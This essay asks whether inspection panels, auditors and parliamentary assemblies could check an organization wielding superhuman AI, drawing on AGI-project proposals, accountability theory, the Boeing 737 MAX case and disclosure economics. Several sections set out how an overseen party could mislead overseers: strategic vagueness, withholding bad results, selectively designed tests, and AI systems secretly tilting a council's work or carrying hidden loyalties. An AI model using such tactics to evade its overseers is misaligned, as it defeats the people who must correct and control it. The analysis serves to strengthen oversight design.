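# Could Human Oversight Bodies Check an Organization Wielding Superhuman AI?

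## What would be overseen, and by whom?

An oversight body is a group of people outside an organization's chain of command whose job is to find out what the organization does and hold it accountable. Governments, development banks, armies and police forces all have some form of oversight body. Overseers rarely know the work as well as the people who do it, and there are nearly always fewer of them. But until now both sides have been human, which limited how far ahead the people under scrutiny could plan, how well they could argue and how many others they could watch at once.

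Advanced AI might change that, because an organization with superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in a given field, could be better at research, persuasion, surveillance or planning than anyone sent to check it. No such organization exists yet, but people have drawn up plans for one, and some of these plans are detailed enough to show where overseers would fit in.

### Plans for a joint project

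The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee.

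The model is Intelsat, which built and ran the first global satellite communications network. The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar 2025) describes how Intelsat based each country's share of the votes on its use of the system. The US had 60.1 percent at the start and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent afterwards. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US plus another 12.5 percent of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. New agreements in 1973 capped the US vote at 40 percent and provided for an assembly with one vote per country.

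Hadshar grants that AGI has higher stakes than satellites and more important military uses. AGI also differs in that it could help an organization outargue its overseers, whereas satellites did not help COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, outargue the delegates who supervised it.

The nine founding members in Forethought's version are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would stop training frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day) outside the project, and the project would hire one or more AI companies to develop its models. The US would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that don't train frontier models without permission.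 Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what rules to train it to follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. All nine founders together hold 67 percent, just over two thirds. However, the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the founders' consent and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that rule, if companies bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares were counted, the US would hold 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could take major decisions alone.

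Under the central bargain in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions, and the US runs the project day to day. Inspectors and auditors normally look at day-to-day conduct, yet the draft treaty sets up no inspectorate, auditor or ombudsman for the project itself, although it has the project check what its members train. Forethought presents the series as tentative, unfinished work that it does not currently plan to pursue.

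In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. She proposes that a civilian-led board of technical experts oversee the project, with authority from Congress to forbid the training or internal use of a new model. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. She also suggests a special inspector general. Inspectors general are watchdogs within US federal agencies, with legal powers to see records, issue subpoenas and hear whistleblowers. She thinks the existing ones probably lack the technical depth for the job, as does the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

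The question arises however many governments take part, even if none do. It would also arise with a private company or an intelligence agency that had AI its overseers could not match. A joint project is a useful example because its members have an obvious reason to want a check on it and on each other.

### Four kinds of overseer, and what counts as a check

Four kinds of body usually do this work. An inspection panel is a small team with the right to enter premises, read files and question staff. Auditors check accounts and procedures against a written standard and report whether they meet it. An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who say the organization has wronged them and recommends a remedy. In a parliamentary assembly, elected representatives, often from several countries, question the organization's leaders and in some organizations vote on the budget. Political scientists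 call it police-patrol oversight when a body looks for violations itself, as inspectors and auditors mostly do, and fire-alarm oversight when it waits for someone to complain, as an ombudsman mostly does.

A body can have any of these titles and check nothing. A usable test comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given agency was accountable at all. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, here the organization and its overseer, and the relationship has three parts:

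- The actor must inform the forum about its conduct.
- The forum can question the actor, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate, and the actor has to answer.
- The forum can pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

On this account, all three are required. Publishing documents is not enough, because publication alone does not give anyone in particular the job of examining them. Explaining oneself to a committee is not enough either if a bad explanation can have no consequences.

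Someone other than the overseer can impose the consequences. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and many audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations. They rely on a parliament to press a minister, who presses the head of the agency. So an ombudsman's finding is about as effective as the pressure parliament puts behind it, and that pressure works only while the organization needs something from parliament, such as money or legal permission.

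Accountability also comes late. Bovens describes it as retrospective, though he adds that the prospect of having to explain oneself can prevent some misconduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise places it mainly after the event. That is tolerable when an official misspends a budget, since someone can recover the money or dismiss the official. It is much less tolerable when an organization deploys an AI system that leaves no one able to hold it to account.

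### How capable AI is now

AI is well ahead of most people in some fields and behind good professionals in others. Its clearest successes are on questions whose answers people can check. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that by 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating PhD-level experts on advanced science questions and outranking more than 99 percent of human competitors in contest programming.

AI systems then took on longer tasks. A test called CORE-Bench gives a system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reports that systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and, fifteen months later, scored too high for the test to measure further progress. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, could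 handle tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours. METR's tests could not measure much beyond that.

Original research is harder, and people remain in charge of it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that, by its own figures, its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

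METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of help from AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding concerns "well specified tasks", which a program can grade, and may not hold for messier ones. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR did not think that AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development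 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This evidence is strongest for programming and for research with a measurable result. Misleading an inspector and planning how to get around a parliament are messy tasks in METR's sense, so a doubling on graded tasks is weak evidence of how well an AI could do them.

The volume of an AI's output could also make oversight difficult. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human review of code had become the constraint inside Anthropic because Claude was producing so much of it. Those reviewers were the company's own people, who had access and background knowledge that an outsider would lack.

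### Equal AI, lagging AI and decisive advantage

How this affects an oversight body depends heavily on the overseers' own AI. If it is as good as the organization's, they can use it to read records and test claims as fast as the organization produces them. The organization still knows more about its own conduct than the overseers do (information asymmetry), but this has always been true of audited ministries and banks.

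Overseers may have less capable AI than the organization they oversee. An organization has exclusive access when it can use AI capabilities that nobody else can, including its overseers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of how AI could put power into very few hands, notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. Access to the best systems could narrow much further if AI becomes more dangerous or the market becomes less competitive.

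A joint project like the one Forethought describes would tend towards exclusive access by design. Forethought wants it to hold at least a short-term monopoly on AGI and to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its overseers could have AI as capable as the project's only if the project gave it to them.

The faster AI progresses, the more it matters if overseers' AI lags behind the organization's. METR estimated that Anthropic's models advanced as far on benchmarks in one year as they had in the two years up to October 2025. At that rate, overseers using year-old AI are as far behind as they would once have been using two-year-old AI. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company's AI systems quietly tilt a government council's work in the company's favor, leaving traces too subtle for less advanced models to detect.

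The worst case for overseers is a decisive advantage, a lead in AI so large that the organization could defy any outside body that tried to stop it. In the usual story, AI becomes able to do AI research, better AI builds better AI, and whoever gets there first pulls ahead before rivals can respond. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme version, in which an actor has so much skilled AI labor that it could overpower a country through strategy and persuasion, or by secretly building a military force. It calls this idea "even more sci-fi" than an automated coup and gives reasons why a lasting lead might never appear: the feedback loop might not start, it might fizzle out and let laggards catch up, or commercial competition might keep strong models in many hands.

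In Bovens's terms, a decisive advantage first undermines the assembly's ability to impose consequences. The organization could file honest reports and answer every question, yet still do as it liked. If the overseers' AI lags behind the organization's, the trouble begins at an earlier stage, because the overseers may not be able to tell whether the reports and answers are true.

### An invented example

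To show the scale of the problem, this section uses a hypothetical joint project that runs 30,000 AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. An inspection panel of 30 people has the right to enter the project's sites, read its records and question its staff. The panel reports to an assembly of parliamentarians from the member countries, which meets four times a year. The three cases differ in whether the panel has its own AI and how good that AI is.

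The project, the panel and the assembly are fictional, but the number of agents has a real counterpart. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company counted more than a billion agent decisions that month.

The invented project has a thousand agents for each inspector. If they made decisions at the same rate as Anthropic's agents, they would make about three billion between sittings of the assembly, or about a hundred million for each member of the panel.

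## Can overseers check experts who know far more than they do?

People without specialist training already supervise experts. Legislators who never studied economics question central bankers, and judges who never studied chemistry rule on air pollution limits. They couldn't do the work they check, and an inspector at a joint AI project wouldn't need to be able to build its AI either.

Overseers do need to understand enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. They point out that reviewers can miss a failure because they make mistakes or because they don't know enough to recognize it. Further review can fix the mistakes but can't make up for missing knowledge, so expanding the invented panel from 30 inspectors to 300 would help only with the mistakes.

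### What overseers use in place of expertise

Overseers get around their lack of expertise in four main ways.

They can look at results. A hospital's board can't judge a surgeon's technique, but it can count how many of her patients die. This works only if the results appear in time to act on them, and if the board can tell whether the surgeon caused them. (She might take the hardest cases.)

Overseers can demand reasons and records from experts. If an agency has to write down what it decided, why, and on what evidence, a judge who doesn't know the right pollution limit can still notice that the agency ignored a major study or contradicted itself.

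Overseers can turn to rival experts, such as a parliament's own economists, another government's scientists or a competitor's engineers. These rivals don't have to be as good as the experts they check, because finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than constructing the argument.

Finally, overseers can choose who does the job and replace anyone who does it badly. Picking a trustworthy person takes less technical knowledge than checking her decisions. But overseers still need evidence from results, records or rivals to know whom to replace.

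### Central banks

Central banks are a good example of non-experts successfully overseeing experts. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy now and let inflation come later, so many countries leave interest rates to experts whom politicians can't direct. The legislature then has to supervise people who know far more about monetary policy than it does.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) matches the usual arrangements for overseeing central banks to the three parts of accountability that Bovens describes. Central banks inform the public through published minutes and press conferences. Their leaders must testify before legislators, who can question them. Politicians control appointments, so a governor who performs badly may lose the job.

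Suppose a central bank's target is 2 percent inflation and prices rise by 6 percent. A legislator needs no economic model to see that the bank missed. The governor might blame a jump in energy prices, and judging that excuse does take economics. But legislators have staff economists who can judge it, and so can economists at universities and commercial banks, who work from much the same public data. If the excuse is poor, the government can choose someone else when the governor's term ends.

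The bank's narrow mandate also helps. Rost cites Paul Tucker, a former central banker, who argues that delegation to an independent agency is legitimate only if the agency has a clear and limited mandate, has to be transparent and faces explicit constraints. An inflation target is about as clear as a mandate can be. The bank also doesn't usually compile the inflation figures it is judged by. In the US, for instance, government statistical agencies do this, not the Federal Reserve.

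Members of a joint AI project would want to know whether it had used its models against one of them or trained a model it had promised not to train, but no public statistic like the inflation rate would show this. Overseers would have to rely more on records, rivals and dismissal.

### The capability-accountability trap

Most government agencies have vaguer mandates than central banks, and overseers have found them harder to check. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces this difficulty in the United States back to the railroads. In 1871 a train crash near Boston killed 29 people. The railroad was liable for negligence, but an investigation found that it had broken no existing law. Legislatures and courts also couldn't work out a "just and reasonable" fare or freight rate for a particular railroad. In 1887 Congress created an expert body, the Interstate Commerce Commission,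 to deal with such questions.

The commission's statistics and specialists created a new problem, because outsiders could do little if it misjudged the market. Judges couldn't evaluate its economic analysis, legislators met too rarely to step in, and voters couldn't remove the commissioners. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs expertise to manage a new technology, but that expertise makes its decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand, and they can't hold an agency to account for decisions they don't understand. He calls the missing quality "scrutability", meaning that outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and tell who was responsible for it.

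On Caputo's account, US law has responded with the same three devices ever since:

- Congress and the courts divide up authority, so that it is clear who decides what.
- Agencies have to decide on the basis of a written record and give reasons.
- Agencies and the companies they regulate have to disclose information.

These devices let judges review a decision without redoing the agency's work. In a 1913 railroad case, the Supreme Court would not review the commission's conclusions, but it would check that the commission had enough evidence and had followed fair procedures. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applied a similar approach to federal agencies in general. From 1971 courts looked harder at how an agency had reasoned, checking whether it had considered all the relevant factors, but they still did not judge whether its decision was right.

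In *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Reviewing procedure is better than nothing, since an agency that has to justify itself in writing can't easily act on a whim. But a bad decision can still pass if it is well documented. Procedural review also takes a lot of work, because new procedures are added without removing the old ones. In Caputo's example, a recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, the agency took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Poorer groups often can't hire people to work through all this, as well-funded companies can.

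The Supreme Court, however, ended deference to agencies' legal interpretations in 2024, and in June 2026 it overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo reads these decisions as an attempt to move power to institutions that people can understand, while sacrificing expertise the government needs. He would prefer to keep the expertise and use AI to make agencies' records easier to examine. He acknowledges that politics also shaped this history and that he focuses on the technology.

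Procedural review would probably be weaker against an organization with superhuman AI. It works partly because a convincing record is hard to fake. An official who decides something for a bad reason has to work to write a well-evidenced justification that fits everything else in the file, and a careful reader may notice inconsistencies. AI that outperformed human experts at research and argument could easily write such a justification for every decision, so a reviewer who asked only whether the stated reasons were adequate would learn very little.

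### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new American aircraft are safe. It has limited staff, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking, and it has relied on them more as aircraft have become more complex. Boeing employees called authorized representatives acted on the FAA's behalf. The program was meant for low-risk and well-understood designs, so that the FAA could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones.

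The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this went wrong. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when the plane's angle was safe.

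Boeing knew early on that MCAS might be dangerous. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents recording the result.

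In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave the MCAS software more power over the plane at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

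A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The plane was still grounded 18 months later, and Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

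Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, something was wrong with the rules. This is the weakness of procedural review that Caputo describes, and the 1871 case was similar in that the railroad had broken no law.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, which is a reason for caution about how the report divides the blame. The delegation figures and the quotations from Boeing's minutes are more reliable because they come from documents.

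All four substitutes for expertise failed at the FAA. The decisive result came only with the first crash, which killed 189 people. The records that mattered stayed inside Boeing, and the people who should have passed them on worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure". The FAA had its own experts, but its managers overruled them in Boeing's favor on a rudder cable problem on the MAX and on lightning protection for another Boeing plane, the 787.

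Penalties were weak too. Boeing knew from August 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the MAX fleet, yet it kept delivering planes. Three years later, as far as the House committee could tell, the FAA still hadn't penalized Boeing for this.

However, the danger the FAA missed wasn't too hard to understand. A member of Congress with no engineering background can see the problem if a test pilot needs 10 seconds to react and the guidance allows four. Expertise mattered indirectly. The FAA handed so much of the work to Boeing because planes had become complex and the agency was short of staff, and it then depended on Boeing to tell it what it needed to know.

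The committee's own investigation supports this. The committee needed 18 months, an estimated 600,000 pages of records, about two dozen interviews and the help of whistleblowers, but it worked out what had happened. It could because Boeing's staff had discussed their plans and worries in emails and minutes that other people could read.

### When the checks fail together

In an April 2026 preprint, Rost argues that a much wider gap in ability would change how oversight fails. He considers a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human institution. Governments give it authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and keep the legal power to suspend it. He assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. He applies six tests to this arrangement, and the accountability test is the most relevant to inspectors and auditors.

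Rost says the three parts of accountability are independent checks on a central bank. Even if the minutes reveal very little, legislators can still question the governor and the government can still replace her. Bovens requires all three parts, but Rost argues that a weakness in one doesn't automatically weaken the others.

With his hypothetical AI, all three get worse at once:

- Transparency suffers because overseers can see what the AI decides but have only partial methods for finding out how it decided.
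- Answerability suffers because the AI can explain itself, but overseers can't judge whether the explanation is any good.
- Sanctions suffer because the AI may be able to get around them, and replacing an official has no real equivalent when the official isn't a person.

Judging the AI by its results wouldn't help much either, because overseers would struggle to work out what would have happened without it, and the AI could anticipate and influence the measures they used. All the checks rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI for themselves, so if they lose that ability, all the checks fail together.

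Whether overseers can check an AI depends a lot on why they can't follow its reasoning. Rost calls a system opaque if outsiders lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it, and incomprehensible if they couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access.

His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could understand, but its developer kept the details as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores if they were warned about its limitations. A 200-page legal judgment is hard to read, but it is neither opaque nor incomprehensible, because a diligent reader can understand it.

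Better tools or stronger disclosure laws might fix opacity, but they would not fix incomprehensibility. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case for an AI far beyond human ability, because an AI that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose its advantage. This seems too quick, because people can often check an answer they could never have found, as when a mathematician verifies someone else's proof. An AI might be far better than people at finding plans and still be able to justify many of them in terms people can check. Rost says his conclusions would change substantially if the problem turned out to be mainly opacity. He classes the accountability failure as "contingent", meaning technical progress might fix it, although he adds that this label may understate how deep the joint failure goes.

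His conclusion also depends partly on how he defines a radical gap. He calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to keep the checks going, so it follows almost by definition that the checks fail across one. His more interesting claim is that they fail together and for the same reason, but he offers no way to measure how wide the gap has to be. He does answer the related complaint that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject rule by a superhuman AI. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the framework. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can be used to distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't show where the threshold for a radical gap lies.

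The 737 MAX suggests that checks can fail together even when overseers know only modestly less than the experts. The FAA didn't know about the redesign, so it didn't ask about it and had no grounds to penalize anyone. That one gap in its information disabled all three parts of accountability. Rost's claim that the checks are independent under ordinary conditions therefore seems too strong when the organization controls what its overseers see. The failure at Boeing was temporary, because the crashes exposed the facts.

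### An organization still has people in it

Rost considers an AI that holds authority itself. In a joint AI project, people would hold authority and use AI to exercise it. This difference affects some of his steps more than others.

Overseeing an organization rather than an AI makes the biggest difference to sanctions. A project's director can lose her job or go to prison, so Rost's point that there is nobody to replace doesn't apply. His other worry, that the AI could evade any sanction, applies to an organization only if it has a decisive advantage, or at least enough power to protect its staff from courts and governments.

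Overseers could also ask the project's officials many useful questions that aren't about how the AI thinks, such as who authorized a task, what instructions the AI received and who checked the result. But the officials may not know the answers. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer on the 737 MAX, told the House committee that when he approved the MCAS redesign he didn't know that the software relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had found it catastrophic. He said he had relied on his engineers. A director who approves the plans of thousands of AI agents could truthfully say the same. A rule holding officials responsible for whatever they approve, even if they didn't understand it, would at least give them a reason to find out what they are approving.

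How much an AI's incomprehensibility undermines transparency depends on the violation. Suppose that the member countries forbid the hypothetical project to spy on them and require it to declare all its data centers. An inspector who finds an instruction to read a member government's email, or an undeclared warehouse full of AI chips, can recognize the violation without understanding the AI. Incomprehensibility matters more when the violation is inside the AI or its reasoning. The inspector might need to know whether a model has a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one government against its stated purpose, or whether a long technical argument that a new model is safe has a subtle flaw. By Manheim and Homewood's reasoning, more inspectors of the same kind wouldn't help in these cases.

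Even a violation that is easy to understand can be hard to find, and superhuman AI could help the project hide it. Concealment is also a greater risk here than in Rost's hypothetical, which assumes an AI that tries to fulfill its mandate. The project's human leaders might intend to break the rules, and the threat of prison would give them a strong reason to hide violations.

His argument that the checks fail together therefore also applies to an organization, but they would usually fail because overseers lacked facts, not because they couldn't understand the reasoning. If the inspectors never hear about the undeclared data center, they won't ask the director about it, and the assembly will have no reason to dismiss her.

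## What can overseers learn from an organization's own reports?

Inspectors usually have to ask an organization for the facts they lack, as the FAA did with Boeing. A panel overseeing a joint AI project would likewise get much of its information from the project. But the people running the project would have a stake in the panel's conclusions, so the panel would have to decide how much of that information to believe.

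Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with a seller and a buyer in place of the project and the panel. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their work into two approaches. In one, the informed side can say anything, while in the other it can withhold information but can't lie. In a later approach, the informed side can choose which tests to run.

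All three assume that the less informed side is perfectly rational. It knows what the other side wants and draws the right conclusion from every report, so eloquence has no effect on it. Real inspectors might do worse, especially if AI is good at persuading people.

### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the invented project has a new model whose safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). Only the project knows the value. The panel decides how freely the project may use the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the freedom to match the safety. The project always wants the freedom to be 0.1 higher than the safety, and this 0.1 is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the panel's decision and the decision that side wanted.

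If the panel believed whatever number the project reported, the project would report 0.1 more than the true number. The panel would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the project would add 0.2, and so on. An exact number is therefore never credible.

Vaguer statements can be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its strategy, the informed side in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

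Say the project has two messages, "low" and "high", and switches between them at some value t. The split follows in three steps:

- After "low", the panel knows that the truth is between 0 and t, so it chooses the midpoint, t/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + t)/2.
- If the truth is exactly t, the project must be indifferent between the messages. The decision it wants, t + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the panel's two choices, which is (1 + 2t)/4.
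- Solving t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4 gives t = 0.3.

"Low" means anything from 0 to 0.3, and the panel chooses 0.15. "High" means anything from 0.3 to 1, and the panel chooses 0.65.

A third message wouldn't work. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, restate the rule that each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Even if the lowest interval had almost no length, three intervals would need a total length of 1.2, but only 1 is available. With a bias of 0.25, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by 1, which leaves no room for the first. At that bias or any larger one, the project's statements convey nothing. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a general formula for these thresholds, which allows at most two messages for any bias from 1/12 up to 1/4.

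A two-message report is still much better than no report. It reduces the panel's expected loss by 63 percent, to about 0.031 from the roughly 0.083 it would expect if it had no report and chose 0.5.

The panel also learns more from "low" than from "high", because "low" covers a much narrower range. The project wants more freedom, so it has little reason to understate the model's safety. Overseers can generally give more weight to an organization's report when it admits a problem than when it offers reassurance.

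This is the best the two sides can do, and they might do worse. The lecture deck *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) shows that there is always another equilibrium in which the panel ignores the project and the project talks nonsense. The words also have no fixed meaning, so the project could use the names of football teams if the panel knew the code.

In experiments, people often reveal more than the theory allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the same of AI when they collected nearly 40,000 messages from eight models assigned the role of biased adviser. Under the theory, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 can convey at most 18 percent of the information about the truth, by their measure. The models conveyed about 82 percent on average, excluding one that often ignored the required format. They mostly stated the truth plus their bias, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. Telling them to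 maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

That is only mildly reassuring, because an organization that wanted vague reports could prompt its models to write them. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory allows, the reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models could be strategically vague but weren't unless prompted. In addition, the receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that learned to remove the bias because the researchers had fitted it to the true answers. An inspection panel would rarely see enough true answers to do this.

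### Reports that can be vague but not false

Overseers can learn much more from an organization's reports if they can check them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can't gain by being vague, so he might as well state the number.

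Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom mentions regulated firms and their regulators as another such case.

This would be very useful to an oversight body, which wouldn't need to search the project's files. It could ask for the results of a safety test, assume the worst if the project refused, and wait for the project to hand them over.

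The result depends on several assumptions, though. Overseers must know that the organization has the information, just as Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. They must also act on their suspicions, which buyers do by paying less. A panel could do so by refusing permission, but not if it needed proof of wrongdoing first.

Checking also has to be practical. Grossman notes that a doctor who wanted to explain his ulcer research to a patient might first have to give her four years of medical training. Where direct checking is impractical, he suggests a warranty against something that is easy to observe. A car buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but she can tell when it breaks down. The project could similarly agree to pay a large penalty if anyone found an undeclared data center, and the panel could treat a refusal as a bad sign. But the promise would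 be of little use if nobody could find the data center or collect the penalty.

Milgrom explicitly makes the stronger assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each fact. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones. If the invented panel could read only 30 of 3,000 test reports, the project would send its 30 best. The panel would assume that the other 2,970 were no better than the worst of the 30, so it wouldn't be fooled, but it would learn little about how bad they were. It would learn more by choosing 30 at random.

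### When silence has an innocent explanation

An organization might say nothing because it has nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when disclosing it wouldn't hurt the company's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't be sure a manager has the information. Managers can't prove that they have no forecast, so a manager with a bad one can pretend to have none.

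An example shows how much this lets an organization hide. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and there is a 75 percent chance that the project has run the test. The project can withhold a score but can't lie about it, and it wants the panel to think the score is as high as possible.

Imagine 400 such projects. A hundred haven't run the test and would average 50 if they did. The other 300 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the 100 projects that scored below 33⅓ stay silent, their average score is 16⅔, so the average across all 200 silent projects is 33⅓. The panel should therefore expect a silent project to score 33⅓, which means a project that scored 20 gains by staying silent, while one that scored 40 gains by reporting its score. Every score in the bottom third stays hidden even though the panel reasons correctly.

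Disclosure becomes complete again only when overseers are certain that the information exists. The project could still hide every score below 20 even if there were a 15 in 16 chance that it had run the test.

Overseers can remove the innocent explanation for a missing score by requiring the project to run a particular test by a particular date. The panel then knows that a score should exist and can treat a missing one as a failure. Requiring the project to log every test it runs would also help, provided the panel could check that the log was complete. But such rules cover only tests that somebody outside the project thought to require.

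### Tests that the organization designs

An organization may also be able to choose what information exists. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows he wants a conviction. The paper shows that he can still get many more convictions than there are guilty defendants.

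The same numbers apply directly to an inspection panel. Suppose the panel thinks a new model has a 30 percent chance of complying with the rules, and it approves a model only if that chance is at least 50 percent. It then approves nothing without a test, but a perfect test would lead it to approve the 30 percent of models that comply.

The project can get more models approved with a less accurate test. Of 100 models, 30 comply. The project designs a test that all 30 pass, along with 30 of the 70 violators. The other 40 violators fail. Sixty models pass, and half of them comply, so a pass raises the panel's estimate of the chance that a model complies to 50 percent. That is just enough for approval, and the panel approves all 60.

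No honestly reported test could get the project more than 60 approvals. At least half of the approved models must comply, or the panel wouldn't approve them, and only 30 models comply.

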